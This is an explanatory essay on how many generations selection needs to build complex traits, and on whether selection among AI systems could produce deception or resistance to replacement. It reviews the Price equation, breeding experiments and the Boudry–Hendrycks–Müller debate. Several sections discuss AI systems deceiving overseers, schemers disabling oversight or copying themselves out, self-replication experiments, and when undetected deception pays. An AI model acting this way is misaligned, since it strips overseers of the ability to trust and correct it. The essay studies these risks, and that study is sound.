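# How many generations of selection complex goal-directed traits need, and whether selection could create them in AI systems

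## What selection can do, and what counts as a complex goal-directed trait

In natural selection, some variants in a population become more common because they leave more offspring. Charles Darwin proposed it in 1859 to explain how plants and animals come to fit their surroundings. A farmer who breeds only from the best milkers relies on the same logic, and so does a company that tests a hundred versions of an AI system, keeps two and builds the next versions from those.

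Selection can spread a trait that some members of a population already have. Given enough generations, it can also help build a trait that none of them has, but this usually takes far longer. How much longer matters to a current dispute over whether selection among AI systems could produce deception, resistance to replacement or other behaviour that no developer wanted.

### The conditions for selection

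*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), some kinds of individual survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential reproduction), and the offspring of successful parents tend to succeed too (heredity). For example, long legs might help wolves catch prey. If every wolf had legs of the same length, selection would have nothing to act on. If leg length made no difference to the number of pups, long legs would become more or less common only by chance. And if the pups' leg length bore no relation to their parents', the next generation wouldn't inherit the advantage.

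Selection does not require genes, or even life. Lewontin noted that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture, and that selection does not require scarcity. If two bacterial strains grow in unlimited broth, the one that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population. He also described test-tube experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues combined RNA with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of raw material. Copying errors produced mutant RNAs, and some of them took over. In the presence of a chemical that hampers copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and one mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Biologists call this reproductive success fitness, and it depends on the environment, so the mutant was fitter than the original only when the chemical was present.

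A mutation is a change that arises in copying. According to *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations*, a central principle of molecular evolution is that the chance of a mutation does not depend on its effect on the organism. Biologists have mostly abandoned the idea that cells can steer their own mutations, which some observations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* once seemed to support. An AI system that edits its successor's code, however, can propose changes with some regard to their likely effect, which is called directed variation.

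A generation is one cycle in which variants make copies, the copies carry some changes, and some variants leave more copies than others. Lewontin's conditions describe a single cycle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that they explain adaptation only if the cycle repeats. Selection is cumulative when each generation starts from what the last one kept. Some biologists list reproduction as a separate condition. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, quotes a textbook by Mark Ridley that lists it first. A round of selection is any step that keeps or copies some variants and drops others, so a developer who tests a hundred versions of an AI system and releases the best has carried one out. This selection is cumulative only if later versions descend from the one released.

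### Complex traits

A complex trait needs many parts working together, so removing one of them usually destroys it. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues applied this test to digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time in a software world called Avida. One lineage evolved a function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The first program that could do this was 60 instructions long. When the team replaced each instruction with a blank, one at a time, 35 of the 60 replacements destroyed EQU.

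Twenty-three populations evolved the function independently, and the number of essential instructions ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. These counts are minimums because the test removes only one instruction at a time. If a program has a spare for some part, it can still perform the function after losing either one, so the test counts neither as essential.

A trait with 35 essential parts doesn't need all of them to arise by chance at once. In that lineage, the ancestor lacked 27 of the 35 instructions essential for EQU. Twenty-six of those were already in place when a single changed instruction completed EQU.

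The geneticist H. J. Muller described in 1918 how this happens. TalkOrigins, an archive of replies to creationist arguments, quotes him as saying that parts that were originally "merely an asset" become necessary once other parts have changed to depend on them. It gives the example of a bridge made of three stones set side by side across a gap. Someone lays a flat slab across the top, which may or may not improve the bridge, and then takes out the middle stone. The bridge was passable at every stage, but removing any of the remaining stones would now make it fail.

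The number of essential parts in a trait measures how much there is to build, but not how long building it takes. It also depends on what one treats as a part. In Avida the obvious unit is an instruction, but a trained neural network has no equally obvious unit, so anyone counting its parts should say how they divided it.

### Goal-directed and strategic traits

A goal-directed trait is a disposition to adjust behaviour to reach the same outcome in varying circumstances. Philosophers have long argued over the exact definition of goal-directedness. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, instead measured two signs of it: persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find a course from different starting points. A homing torpedo shows persistence when it turns back towards its target ship after a passing pod of whales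 diverts it, and plasticity when it finds the ship from either the south or the west.

A thermostat that controls heating and cooling passes the test, because it brings a house to 20 degrees from 14 or from 26, and does so again after someone opens a window. A ball in a bowl also ends up at the bottom from wherever it is released, but few people would say it has a goal. Philosophers call the problem of counting such cases overbreadth. The word "adjust" excludes the ball. A thermostat has a sensor whose reading changes what the heater does, while the ball has no parts that respond to one another, which was the philosopher Ernest Nagel's reason for excluding it. The thermostat shows that a goal-directed system can be made from a handful of parts when it has to keep only one quantity steady.

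*E. coli* in a food gradient is a less tidy case. The bacterium alternates "runs", in which it swims straight, with "tumbles", which point it in a random new direction. When it reaches higher concentrations of the nutrient aspartate, *The Limits of Reductionism in Medicine* explains, it spends more of its time running. The result is a ragged drift towards food. Lee and McShea put numbers on the drift, using camera recordings of bacteria in a narrow channel with a steady gradient of an attractant. Their measure of persistence is

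$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

where $G$ is the number of moves towards the goal, $N$ the total number of moves and $R$ the share of moves towards the goal that a random mover would make. With $R$ at one half, the bacteria scored about 0.04 over most of the channel, which works out at 52 moves in the right direction out of every 100. Plasticity looked much better. A perfect swimmer adds one unit of path for each extra unit of starting distance, and the bacteria added about 1.4 for one finishing line and 2.0 for another (only swimmers that reached the line entered the sample, which may flatter them). A person who searched for a hidden heat source with one fingertip showed the opposite pattern, with higher persistence and lower plasticity. The set-ups differed too much for a contest between species, but the scores do suggest that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly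 separate components.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, separate having a goal from acting as if one had it, and call it debatable whether a bacterium represents its surroundings. If we define goal-directedness by behaviour, we do not need to settle whether the bacterium really has a goal, but we do need to name the outcome, because goals depend on the time horizon. In their example, it is equally valid to say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey and that its goal is to produce offspring.

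Anyone who assumes that a strong chess program has the goal of winning can predict, without reading its code, that it will take an undefended queen. Bourrat and Barron attribute to the philosopher Daniel Dennett the view that descriptions in terms of goals are justified when they predict and explain behavior. The chess program easily meets this standard, because it works towards checkmate from an enormous number of positions and recovers from surprising replies. It does so only within the game, however, and does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

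Chess also involves an opponent, who responds to each move and tries to make it fail. A strategic trait is a goal-directed trait whose success depends on how other agents respond. Deception is the strategic trait that matters most in the debate over AI, though this definition covers only some of what people ordinarily call deception. A coding system that always reports "all tests passed" misleads people, much as a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes misleads birds, but it doesn't adjust its report to the situation. A system that makes the false report only when nobody is going to rerun the tests is behaving strategically. It has to distinguish the two situations and change its report accordingly, so it probably needs more parts than a system that always gives the same report. Lee and McShea's measures don't cover strategic traits, because they assume that the goal stays in place and that the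 things moving toward it don't affect one another.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, who had trained as a chemist, published an equation that separates the work of selection from everything else that changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form equivalent to

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is an individual's score for a trait, which can be a measurement such as length, or 1 if the individual has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is the change in the average score from parents to offspring. A parent's relative fitness, $w$, is its number of offspring divided by the average number, so the mean of $w$ is 1. $\Delta z$ is the average score of a parent's offspring minus the parent's score. The change in the average score equals the covariance of the trait with fitness (the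 tendency of high scorers to leave more offspring than low scorers) plus the average change introduced in copying, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

The offspring average is $\operatorname{E}[w(z+\Delta z)]$, because each parent contributes in proportion to $w$. Subtracting the parental average leaves $\operatorname{E}(wz) - \operatorname{E}(z) + \operatorname{E}(w\Delta z)$. Since $\operatorname{E}(w)=1$, the first two terms equal $\operatorname{E}(wz)-\operatorname{E}(w)\operatorname{E}(z)$, which is the covariance of $w$ and $z$.

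The second term is weighted by fitness, which is easy to overlook. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals who would pass on a badly distorted trait if they reproduced. They leave no offspring, so they add nothing to the term.

Suppose 10 of 100 programs have some trait, and each of the 10 leaves two copies while each of the others leaves one. The next generation has 110 programs, 20 of them with the trait, so the trait's share has risen from 10% to 18.2%. If copying is perfect, the covariance accounts for the whole rise. If one in ten of those 20 copies loses the trait, the second term is negative and the share reaches only 16.4%.

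Now suppose that none of the 100 programs has the trait, so every score is zero. Gardner shows that the covariance equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. The variance here is zero, so the selection term is also zero, however useful the trait would be to its first owner. Only the second term can raise the average. If each program leaves one copy and a single copying error produces the trait, the second term adds one percentage point. The next generation then has a carrier, so the covariance can be positive and selection can start to spread the trait.

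That reasoning holds for a closed population. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) mentions a generalised version of the equation in which immigration and recombination also introduce variants. A newly trained model that joins a population of older ones would count as an immigrant.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from the equation to model AI systems that design their own descendants. Harris calls the equation's two parts the selection term and the mutation term, and expects AI designs to change far more in one generation than genomes do. He shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive fitness beyond what its real capability contributes, evolution will select for both deception and capability. This result applies to reachable programs, meaning those that the chain of designs will at some point produce. The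 mutation term covers how a deceptive program first gets designed.

The equation does not predict anything by itself. Gardner calls it a mathematical identity that defines selection, and *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* adds that the covariance and the copying term may both change in the next generation. Forecasting how many generations a trait will take therefore requires further assumptions, for instance about mutation rates and population size.

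### How new is a new trait?

Existing variation, which biologists call standing variation, is the differences already present when selection begins. New variation arises afterwards, through mutation, training or design. The distinction is clear for a single mutation but much less clear for a whole trait.

Suppose that programs in a population exaggerate their progress in anywhere from 0 to 10% of their reports, and that those that exaggerate more are copied more. Selection can raise the average to 10% without any new variation, and an outside observer may mistake this for a new habit. Raising the average further, to half of all reports for example, would require new variation. Harris derives the general result that, without mutation, mean fitness rises until the population consists only of the fittest type present at the start.

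Evolution can also combine existing parts in new ways. Of the 35 instructions that EQU required in Avida, 22 also served simpler functions that the same program performed. Similarly, one of the laboratory populations of *E. coli* that the biologist Richard Lenski has followed for decades began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The microbiologist Zachary Blount called this "a new trick for E. coli" (quoted in ProSocial World, 2012). The mutation behind it copied and rearranged DNA that the bacteria already had.

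Reuse is also how selection can help produce a trait that nobody has yet. In Price's equation, the covariance for the whole trait is then zero, but some individuals may have some of its parts. If those parts are useful for other reasons, each has a positive covariance of its own, so selection spreads them. A copying error that would once have done nothing can then complete the trait.

A disposition to deceive overseers could fall anywhere in this range. A few variants of an AI system might have it before selection starts, in which case the covariance can be positive in the first round. It might be one change away, if the systems can already model what a reader knows and write false statements on request. Or it might depend on machinery that no variant has and that brings no advantage until it is complete. How many generations does each kind of change take, and which kind would selection among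 AI systems involve?

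## Three views on whether selection could give AI systems new strategic traits

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry writes that a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come either from a programmer or from "thousands of generations of blind selection". Selection is blind when variants survive and copy themselves without anyone choosing which traits to keep. AI systems have no such history, so Boudry sees little reason to expect them to have this desire.

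Some of his critics argue that competition between AI developers already favours traits like deception, and that AI systems can change much faster than organisms. Another objection is that training has already produced strategic behaviour, so selection would only need to spread it.

### Domesticated AI

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, replies to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so aggression reduces a dog's chance of leaving descendants. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich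 think this determines whether AI systems become selfish.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, because people decide what to build and what to release. GPT-5 didn't come about through GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. An AI system that copied itself without human supervision would have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that a population of such systems, competing for computing time and money, would be dangerous.

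Their main objection to Hendrycks is that he uses "natural selection" in two senses. His argument that AI systems are subject to it relies on a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusion that the systems will become selfish holds only for blind selection.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, because the argument implies only that they will have the traits their breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copies.

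An AI system that understood its breeder's selection criteria might hide its selfishness during testing. Boudry and Friederich reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For selection to build up deception gradually, each of many generations would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, and the designers would have to fail to respond effectively at every stage. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. They don't rule out deception arising in some other way and ending in catastrophe, but they set such cases aside as non-Darwinian. This leaves out much of the concern about deceptive AI, since most people who worry about it don't much care whether its origin is Darwinian.

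Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not force developers to breed dangerous systems. They point to airlines, which compete fiercely and yet have become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and its developers don't understand its inner workings. But breeders managed without genetics for most of history, although they occasionally produced a poisonous potato. The airline comparison seems weakest for deception because, unlike a plane crash, successful deception goes unnoticed, so customers and regulators can't punish it.

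Eric Drexler reaches a similar position in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). In machine learning, he argues, selection acts on parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), architectures, training procedures and datasets, and developers keep whichever of these do well on the tasks they care about. Survival has shaped every capacity an animal has, because an animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no further descendants, but a model's own persistence isn't part of its training objective. In Drexler's example, training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

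Drexler also compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, and he does not find the comparison comforting. He worries about systems that become increasingly good at pleasing people in ways that damage their judgement, as social media feeds have done.

Language models sometimes produce lies and threats. Drexler attributes this to what he calls the mimicry channel, through which a model learns patterns from training text full of people who want to survive, seek power and plan ahead, and can act on those patterns when the context activates them. Boudry similarly argues that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He adds that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception seems to reduce fitness at present.

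Drexler's conclusion is more guarded than his title. He distinguishes foundational drives, which evolution has organised a whole animal around, from contingent drives, which can come from mimicry, reinforcement learning or economic pressure. AI systems could well have contingent drives, but he thinks developers can address them through training, design and governance.

Boudry's favourite counterexample to the idea that intelligence brings a will to power is the chess computer. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, yet the programs are no harder to control than they used to be. This shows that one kind of cognitive ability can grow enormously without any drive for dominance. It is weaker evidence about AI agents that work among people, because a human overseer can get in the way of an agent's task, which never happens within a chess game.

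The "thousands of generations" were not calculated. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry writes of "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction", about a thousand times as many. Both figures probably just mean "a very long time". They also concern drives that blind selection has to build, so they don't show how long selection would take to spread a deceptive habit that some systems already had.

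### Competition and the breeder's control

Hendrycks argues, as Boudry and Friederich present him, that companies and governments adopt the most effective AI agents to beat their competitors, and hand over more and more decisions to them. The agents that spread will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints", even if no developer wants this outcome. An agent willing to break a rule when nobody is looking has all the options of an honest agent and a few more, so it will sometimes get better results. A company that rejects such an agent may lose business to a competitor that uses it.

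Evolution sometimes produces altruism, chiefly towards relatives and those who can return a favour. Hendrycks expects neither kind of altruism to protect humans once AI systems are far more capable than we are. He also notes that developers have moved from programs whose rules people could read to neural networks that nobody fully understands. This is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that selfishness has evolved.

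In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning, *Evolvable AI*, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. These two scenarios correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI.

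Boudry reads them as stopping short of Hendrycks's claim that AI systems are already evolving in a Darwinian way, and as arguing that current research is gradually moving towards such evolution. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a software world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, as a sign of the trend. Boudry objects that humans still choose the benchmarks that largely determine which of its versions reproduce.

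The three worry most that developers are breeding for intelligence. Farmers have selected cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps them escape. Humans can control farm animals largely because they are cleverer than the animals, and selection for cognitive ability closes that gap. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, concludes that such selection will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive humans and escape control. The claim about ability is hard to dispute, but the claim about likelihood needs a further reason why a more capable system would use its ability in that way, and Boudry's chess computers count against this second claim.

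The announcement also stresses that AI systems could evolve faster than living things. An AI system can pass on what it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built up at work. It can also improve by design instead of waiting for a useful mutation. An article in Stuff on the PNAS paper compares this to bacteria picking up genes from one another. A language model could predict what functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code and incorporate it. If so, biological timescales could greatly overstate how long AI systems would need.

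Boudry and Friederich draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that the more intelligence directs a process of change, the less it resembles blind selection, and the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that blind selection produces. They apply this even to AI systems that redesign themselves, since those systems would plan their own evolution. Both sides may be right, because directed variation can make evolution faster and also aim it at whatever the designer wants. The traits that result would then depend heavily on who the designer is and what it is trying to achieve.

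The PNAS paper also argues that imperfect attempts to contain evolving AI systems would favour those best at evading control, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts this for feral AI, though he expects a long arms race that neither side finally wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. The argument seems to apply inside a company too. If developers retrain or discard every variant that they catch deceiving them, the deceptive variants they miss remain. Suppose that undetected deception raises a variant's chance of survival by 5 percentage points and detected deception lowers it by 50. Deception then improves a variant's chance of survival on average if developers catch it less than one time in eleven.

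The three also think that AI systems no longer have a single breeder in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and different people want different things from it. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who bred them for many different purposes, and that a model bred for crime serves human purposes just as an addictive cigarette does. This is a fair point about whether the process is blind, but a model that is good at evading filters has a strategic trait regardless of who wanted it.

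### The July 2026 exchange

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", which the journal published together with a reply. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but called the paper's view of how close it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their position on several points, and Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?*.

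They begin with the precautionary principle. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. They want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, although he is open to a special rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks. Neither argument is evidence about how quickly strategic traits evolve.

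Müller and colleagues argue that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and somewhat risky, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently. The comparison is least reassuring for strategic traits, because an AI system that has them could behave differently when it knows it is being tested, which isn't a concern when a farmer measures a cow's milk.

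They disagree more deeply about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans whether it evolved or came from training. A system might use that leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation, and so bring about an ecosystem scenario. Boudry thinks training produces only "the appearance of deception". An animal's deception affects how common its genes become, but he says a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He makes the same distinction for goals, saying that animals have lasting drives tied to self-preservation while AI systems have narrow targets that depend on context.

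Boudry concedes that the appearance alone can be worrying. If a model imitates a con artist well enough to obtain a password, the password is as useful to it as to a real con artist. So the point about leverage holds even if he is right about what goes on inside the model.

Müller and colleagues argue that the threat is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and others in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in the host computers to make unauthorised copies. They say that evolution did not produce these abilities. Copying alone also wouldn't meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he says it seems plausible that some will eventually escape.

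Finally, Boudry objected to the April paper's question of whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". He argued that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving in the wild for hundreds of millions of years. Müller and colleagues agree that the virus had evolved in animals first, and that evolvable AI may be only at an early stage. They say they meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases emerge and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all of them.

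A second letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), followed on 10 July. Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. Their complaint seems reasonable. A company that lets agents copy and modify themselves overnight and reviews the results each Friday has some control over their reproduction, but less than the "absolute and complete" human control that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls for in its announcement. The arrangement isn't an open ecosystem either.

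### Strategic behaviour from training

Most of this debate concerns the copying of whole AI systems, but a kind of selection also takes place inside a single system during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats an AI system's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the system that influence what it does. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. Reinforcement learning rewards certain behaviour, and the patterns that led to that behaviour gain influence. We should therefore expect an AI system to end up with patterns that get themselves selected through the behaviour they cause.

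The post describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Some of the tests contain mistakes, so an agent that only wants to write correct code will lose points on them. The motive the developers intended therefore doesn't earn the highest reward, though several other motives could.

A "fitness-seeker" wants the reward itself, or wants to keep its influence over the system's behaviour. A "schemer" has some further aim, such as more paperclips in the distant future, and does what training rewards so that it will have influence later. A "kludge" is a bundle of narrower motives that together happen to earn full marks, such as one for passing whatever tests are present and another for pleasing the scoring model.

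At their best, all of these produce the same behaviour in training, so developers can't tell from training scores alone which they have. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that they can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. A schemer may try to disable oversight once it has the chance, while a kludge may carry on much as before.

The model doesn't include an estimate of how many generations are needed, but it gives a reason the number could be small. If a system already contains a strategic pattern, even one that rarely affects its behaviour, training can strengthen it as soon as it earns more reward than the alternatives. Such patterns could come from Drexler's mimicry channel. He and Boudry use imitation of human text to explain why deceptive output need not reflect a deep drive, but if they are right, selection also wouldn't have to produce the behaviour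 from scratch. The post's own example is Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that schemed to protect its values in certain contexts, though rarely in general.

This also bears on Boudry's claim that a deceptive model has nothing at stake. He cites Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face survival pressures. But cognitive patterns are made of parameters, and training strengthens or weakens those patterns according to their results. This is a feedback loop, even if it stops when the developers fix the parameters and release the model.

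Schemers won't necessarily win. A schemer might take risks that an ordinary fitness-seeker wouldn't, such as trying to copy itself out of the company's computers, and it might mistake a trap for a real opportunity and lose its influence. The patterns a system starts with also matter. Kludges do badly in unfamiliar situations, where general motives still work, so varied training favours fitness-seekers and schemers. The follow-up post says that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motives, and that cultural processes among AI systems are likely to matter too.

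### Where the views part

The three views differ most on whether the trait already exists. Suppose that 1% of variants deceive their overseers when it benefits them, and that these variants leave twice as many copies as the others. With perfect copying, deceivers will be a majority after seven generations. If no variant deceives, a person or process must first produce one that does, and Boudry's figure of thousands of generations could then be too high or too low.

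How long selection takes to produce a strategic trait depends on whether the early steps are rewarded. Boudry and Friederich imagine designers who notice each small increase in selfishness and select against it. That assumes the early steps look like selfishness, but some may look like progress. Tutoring, for example, requires keeping track of what another person knows, and so does lying. Developers reward this ability because it makes their systems more useful. If deception requires little beyond such abilities, selection for usefulness will already have produced most of what it needs. If deception also requires a lasting drive that brings no benefit until it is complete, the domestication view looks much stronger.

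Directed variation could reduce the number of generations needed for strategic traits to emerge, since one deliberate edit can make several changes that would otherwise need separate random mutations. It could also work against deception, because a designer that wants docile systems can edit for docility. In either case, generation counts from blind evolution would be a poor guide.

Finally, the sides may be counting different things. If only a release counts as a round, AI development is far short of Boudry's figure, because no company has released thousands of successive models. Training involves a very large number of small updates, but an update isn't a generation, because it adjusts one system and doesn't select among competing copies. An update may also achieve more than a generation does. Drexler points out that a failed organism affects the next generation only by being absent from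 it, while even a useless intermediate state in training provides information about how to adjust the system next.

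## How to calculate the number of generations

Population geneticists can calculate the number of generations from a few quantities. The result can be as small as the seven generations in the example of deceivers, as large as Boudry's thousands, or far larger. The right formula depends on whether the trait already exists and, if it doesn't, whether each step towards it brings an advantage.

### Spreading a trait that already exists

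Suppose that a carrier of some trait leaves $r$ copies for every copy that a non-carrier leaves. If $p$ is the carriers' share of the population, their odds are $p/(1-p)$, and these odds multiply by $r$ in each generation:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = r^t \, \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If carriers start at 1% of the population, their odds are 1 to 99. Selection multiplies these odds by $r$ each generation, so carriers become a majority once $r^t$ exceeds 99. The takeover time is therefore $\ln 99 / \ln r$, rounded up. It is 7 generations with a twofold advantage, 49 with a 10% advantage, and 462 with a 1% advantage.

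A trait's initial rarity adds surprisingly few generations. If one variant in a million has the trait, it spreads to a majority in 20 generations with a twofold advantage and in 145 with a 10% advantage. The size of the advantage matters more, since halving a small advantage roughly doubles the number of generations.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) gives an example in which an innovation that raises fitness by 20% comes in ten stages of about 2% each. Carriers of the first stage start as 1 in 16 of the population and need about 130 generations to reach half (the odds formula gives 137). The second stage can effectively begin only after that, so ten such stages would take well over a thousand generations, not counting the time for the fitter variants to arise.

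The formula assumes that every copy of a carrier keeps the trait. A carrier with a 10% advantage leaves 1.1 copies for each copy a rival leaves. If a tenth of those 1.1 copies lose the trait, only 0.99 carriers remain for each rival copy, and the trait slowly disappears.

The calculation also leaves out luck, which matters when carriers are few. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) gives the chance that a single carrier's descendants survive and take over as about $s$, where $s$ is the advantage as a fraction. A lone carrier with a 10% advantage therefore fails about nine times in ten. With ten such carriers, the chance that all fail is still more than a third, but a hundred would almost never all fail.

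The assumption that $r$ is constant is especially doubtful for strategic traits. Overseers who find more deception will probably check more often, so the advantage of deceiving them may shrink as deceivers become common.

### What breeders have achieved

In 1959 researchers in Novosibirsk began breeding silver foxes for friendliness towards people. According to *Human Social Evolution*, they selected about the tamest 10% in each generation, and several generations later most of the foxes sought out human contact, whereas their ancestors had responded to people with fear or aggression. If a single, perfectly inherited gene had made 1% of the founders tame, two generations of selection would have been enough. The first selection would have kept every tame fox and raised their share to 10%, and the second would have kept only tame foxes. Tameness took longer because it doesn't depend on a single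 gene that a fox either has or lacks.

*Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* takes the rapid response in the first ten generations as strong evidence that selection acted on differences already present. Farmers had also bred the foxes in captivity for about 50 years before the experiment, and a few were already less aggressive and more curious than the rest. *Fear and Foxes* reports that some of their ancestors came from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where foxes had fine fur and could reproduce in captivity. Part of the domestication therefore happened before the experiment began, though people often present the experiment as thousands of years of domestication compressed into a few generations.

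Plant breeders in Illinois have selected maize for high or low protein and oil in its kernels since 1896, at one generation a year. The starting population had 8–12% protein. After 100 generations, the high line had 32% and the low line 4%, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. Oil started at 4–6% and reached 20% in the high line and 1% in the low line. The high lines were still responding to selection, according to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, but the low-oil line had almost no oil left to lose.

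Since 1957, breeders in Virginia have selected one line of chickens for high weight at 56 days of age and another for low weight. The founders averaged 878 grams for males and 708 for females. By generation 40, the heavy line averaged 1,522 grams and the light line 181, according to *Imputation-Based Fine-Mapping Suggests That Most QTL in an Outbred Chicken Advanced Intercross*. The heavy line had about doubled in weight and the light line had shrunk to less than a quarter of the founders' weight, which made an eightfold difference between them. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* reports a sixteenfold difference by generation 57. The breeders used very small flocks, choosing a few dozen parents per line from about 150 to 250 birds.

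### Going beyond the original range

When many genes each have a small effect, selection on existing variation can produce traits more extreme than any in the founding population. No founding chicken weighed as little as the average bird in the later light line, and the original maize population probably had no plant with 32% protein.

Suppose that 100 genes affect a chicken's weight, that each has a heavy and a light version, and that the two versions are equally common. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that each bird has one copy of every gene. The average bird has 50 heavy versions, and in a flock of 1,000 nearly every bird has between 35 and 65. The chance that a bird has all 100 is about 1 in $10^{30}$, but all 100 are present in the flock, spread among different birds. If selection raises the share of each heavy version from 50% to 90%, the average bird has 90 of them and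 is heavier than any bird in the original flock, without any new mutations.

Real traits seem to work like this. Researchers who crossed the high-oil and low-oil maize lines at generation 70 found at least 50 stretches of the genome that contributed to the difference in oil, none of which accounted for more than 2% of it, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*. Much variation also survived the selection. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that when breeders began selecting the low lines for higher oil at generation 48, the lines responded rapidly, although the breeders had added no outside plants.

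The gene versions scattered across a population can combine in one individual only if parents mix their genes. If each offspring copies one parent, existing variation can't take the population past its best original member, which is Harris's result about the fittest type present at the start. The same limit applies to a developer who copies AI models whole, but it may not apply to one who merges the parameters of different models.

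New mutations probably also contribute to progress in the longest experiments. Flour beetles kept responding to selection on the weight of their pupae for 130 generations, and *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* gives new mutations as the best explanation for the variation that remained. Some of the century's progress in maize therefore probably came from mutations that arose after 1896.

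These experiments changed how much of something an organism had. The extra protein in the Illinois maize is mainly zein, a storage protein that maize already makes. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* reports that teosinte, the wild ancestor of maize, has about 30% protein, so a century of selection roughly restored the protein content that maize had lost during domestication. This didn't require assembling parts that were useless separately.

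### Building by small rewarded steps

Breeders predict their progress with the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

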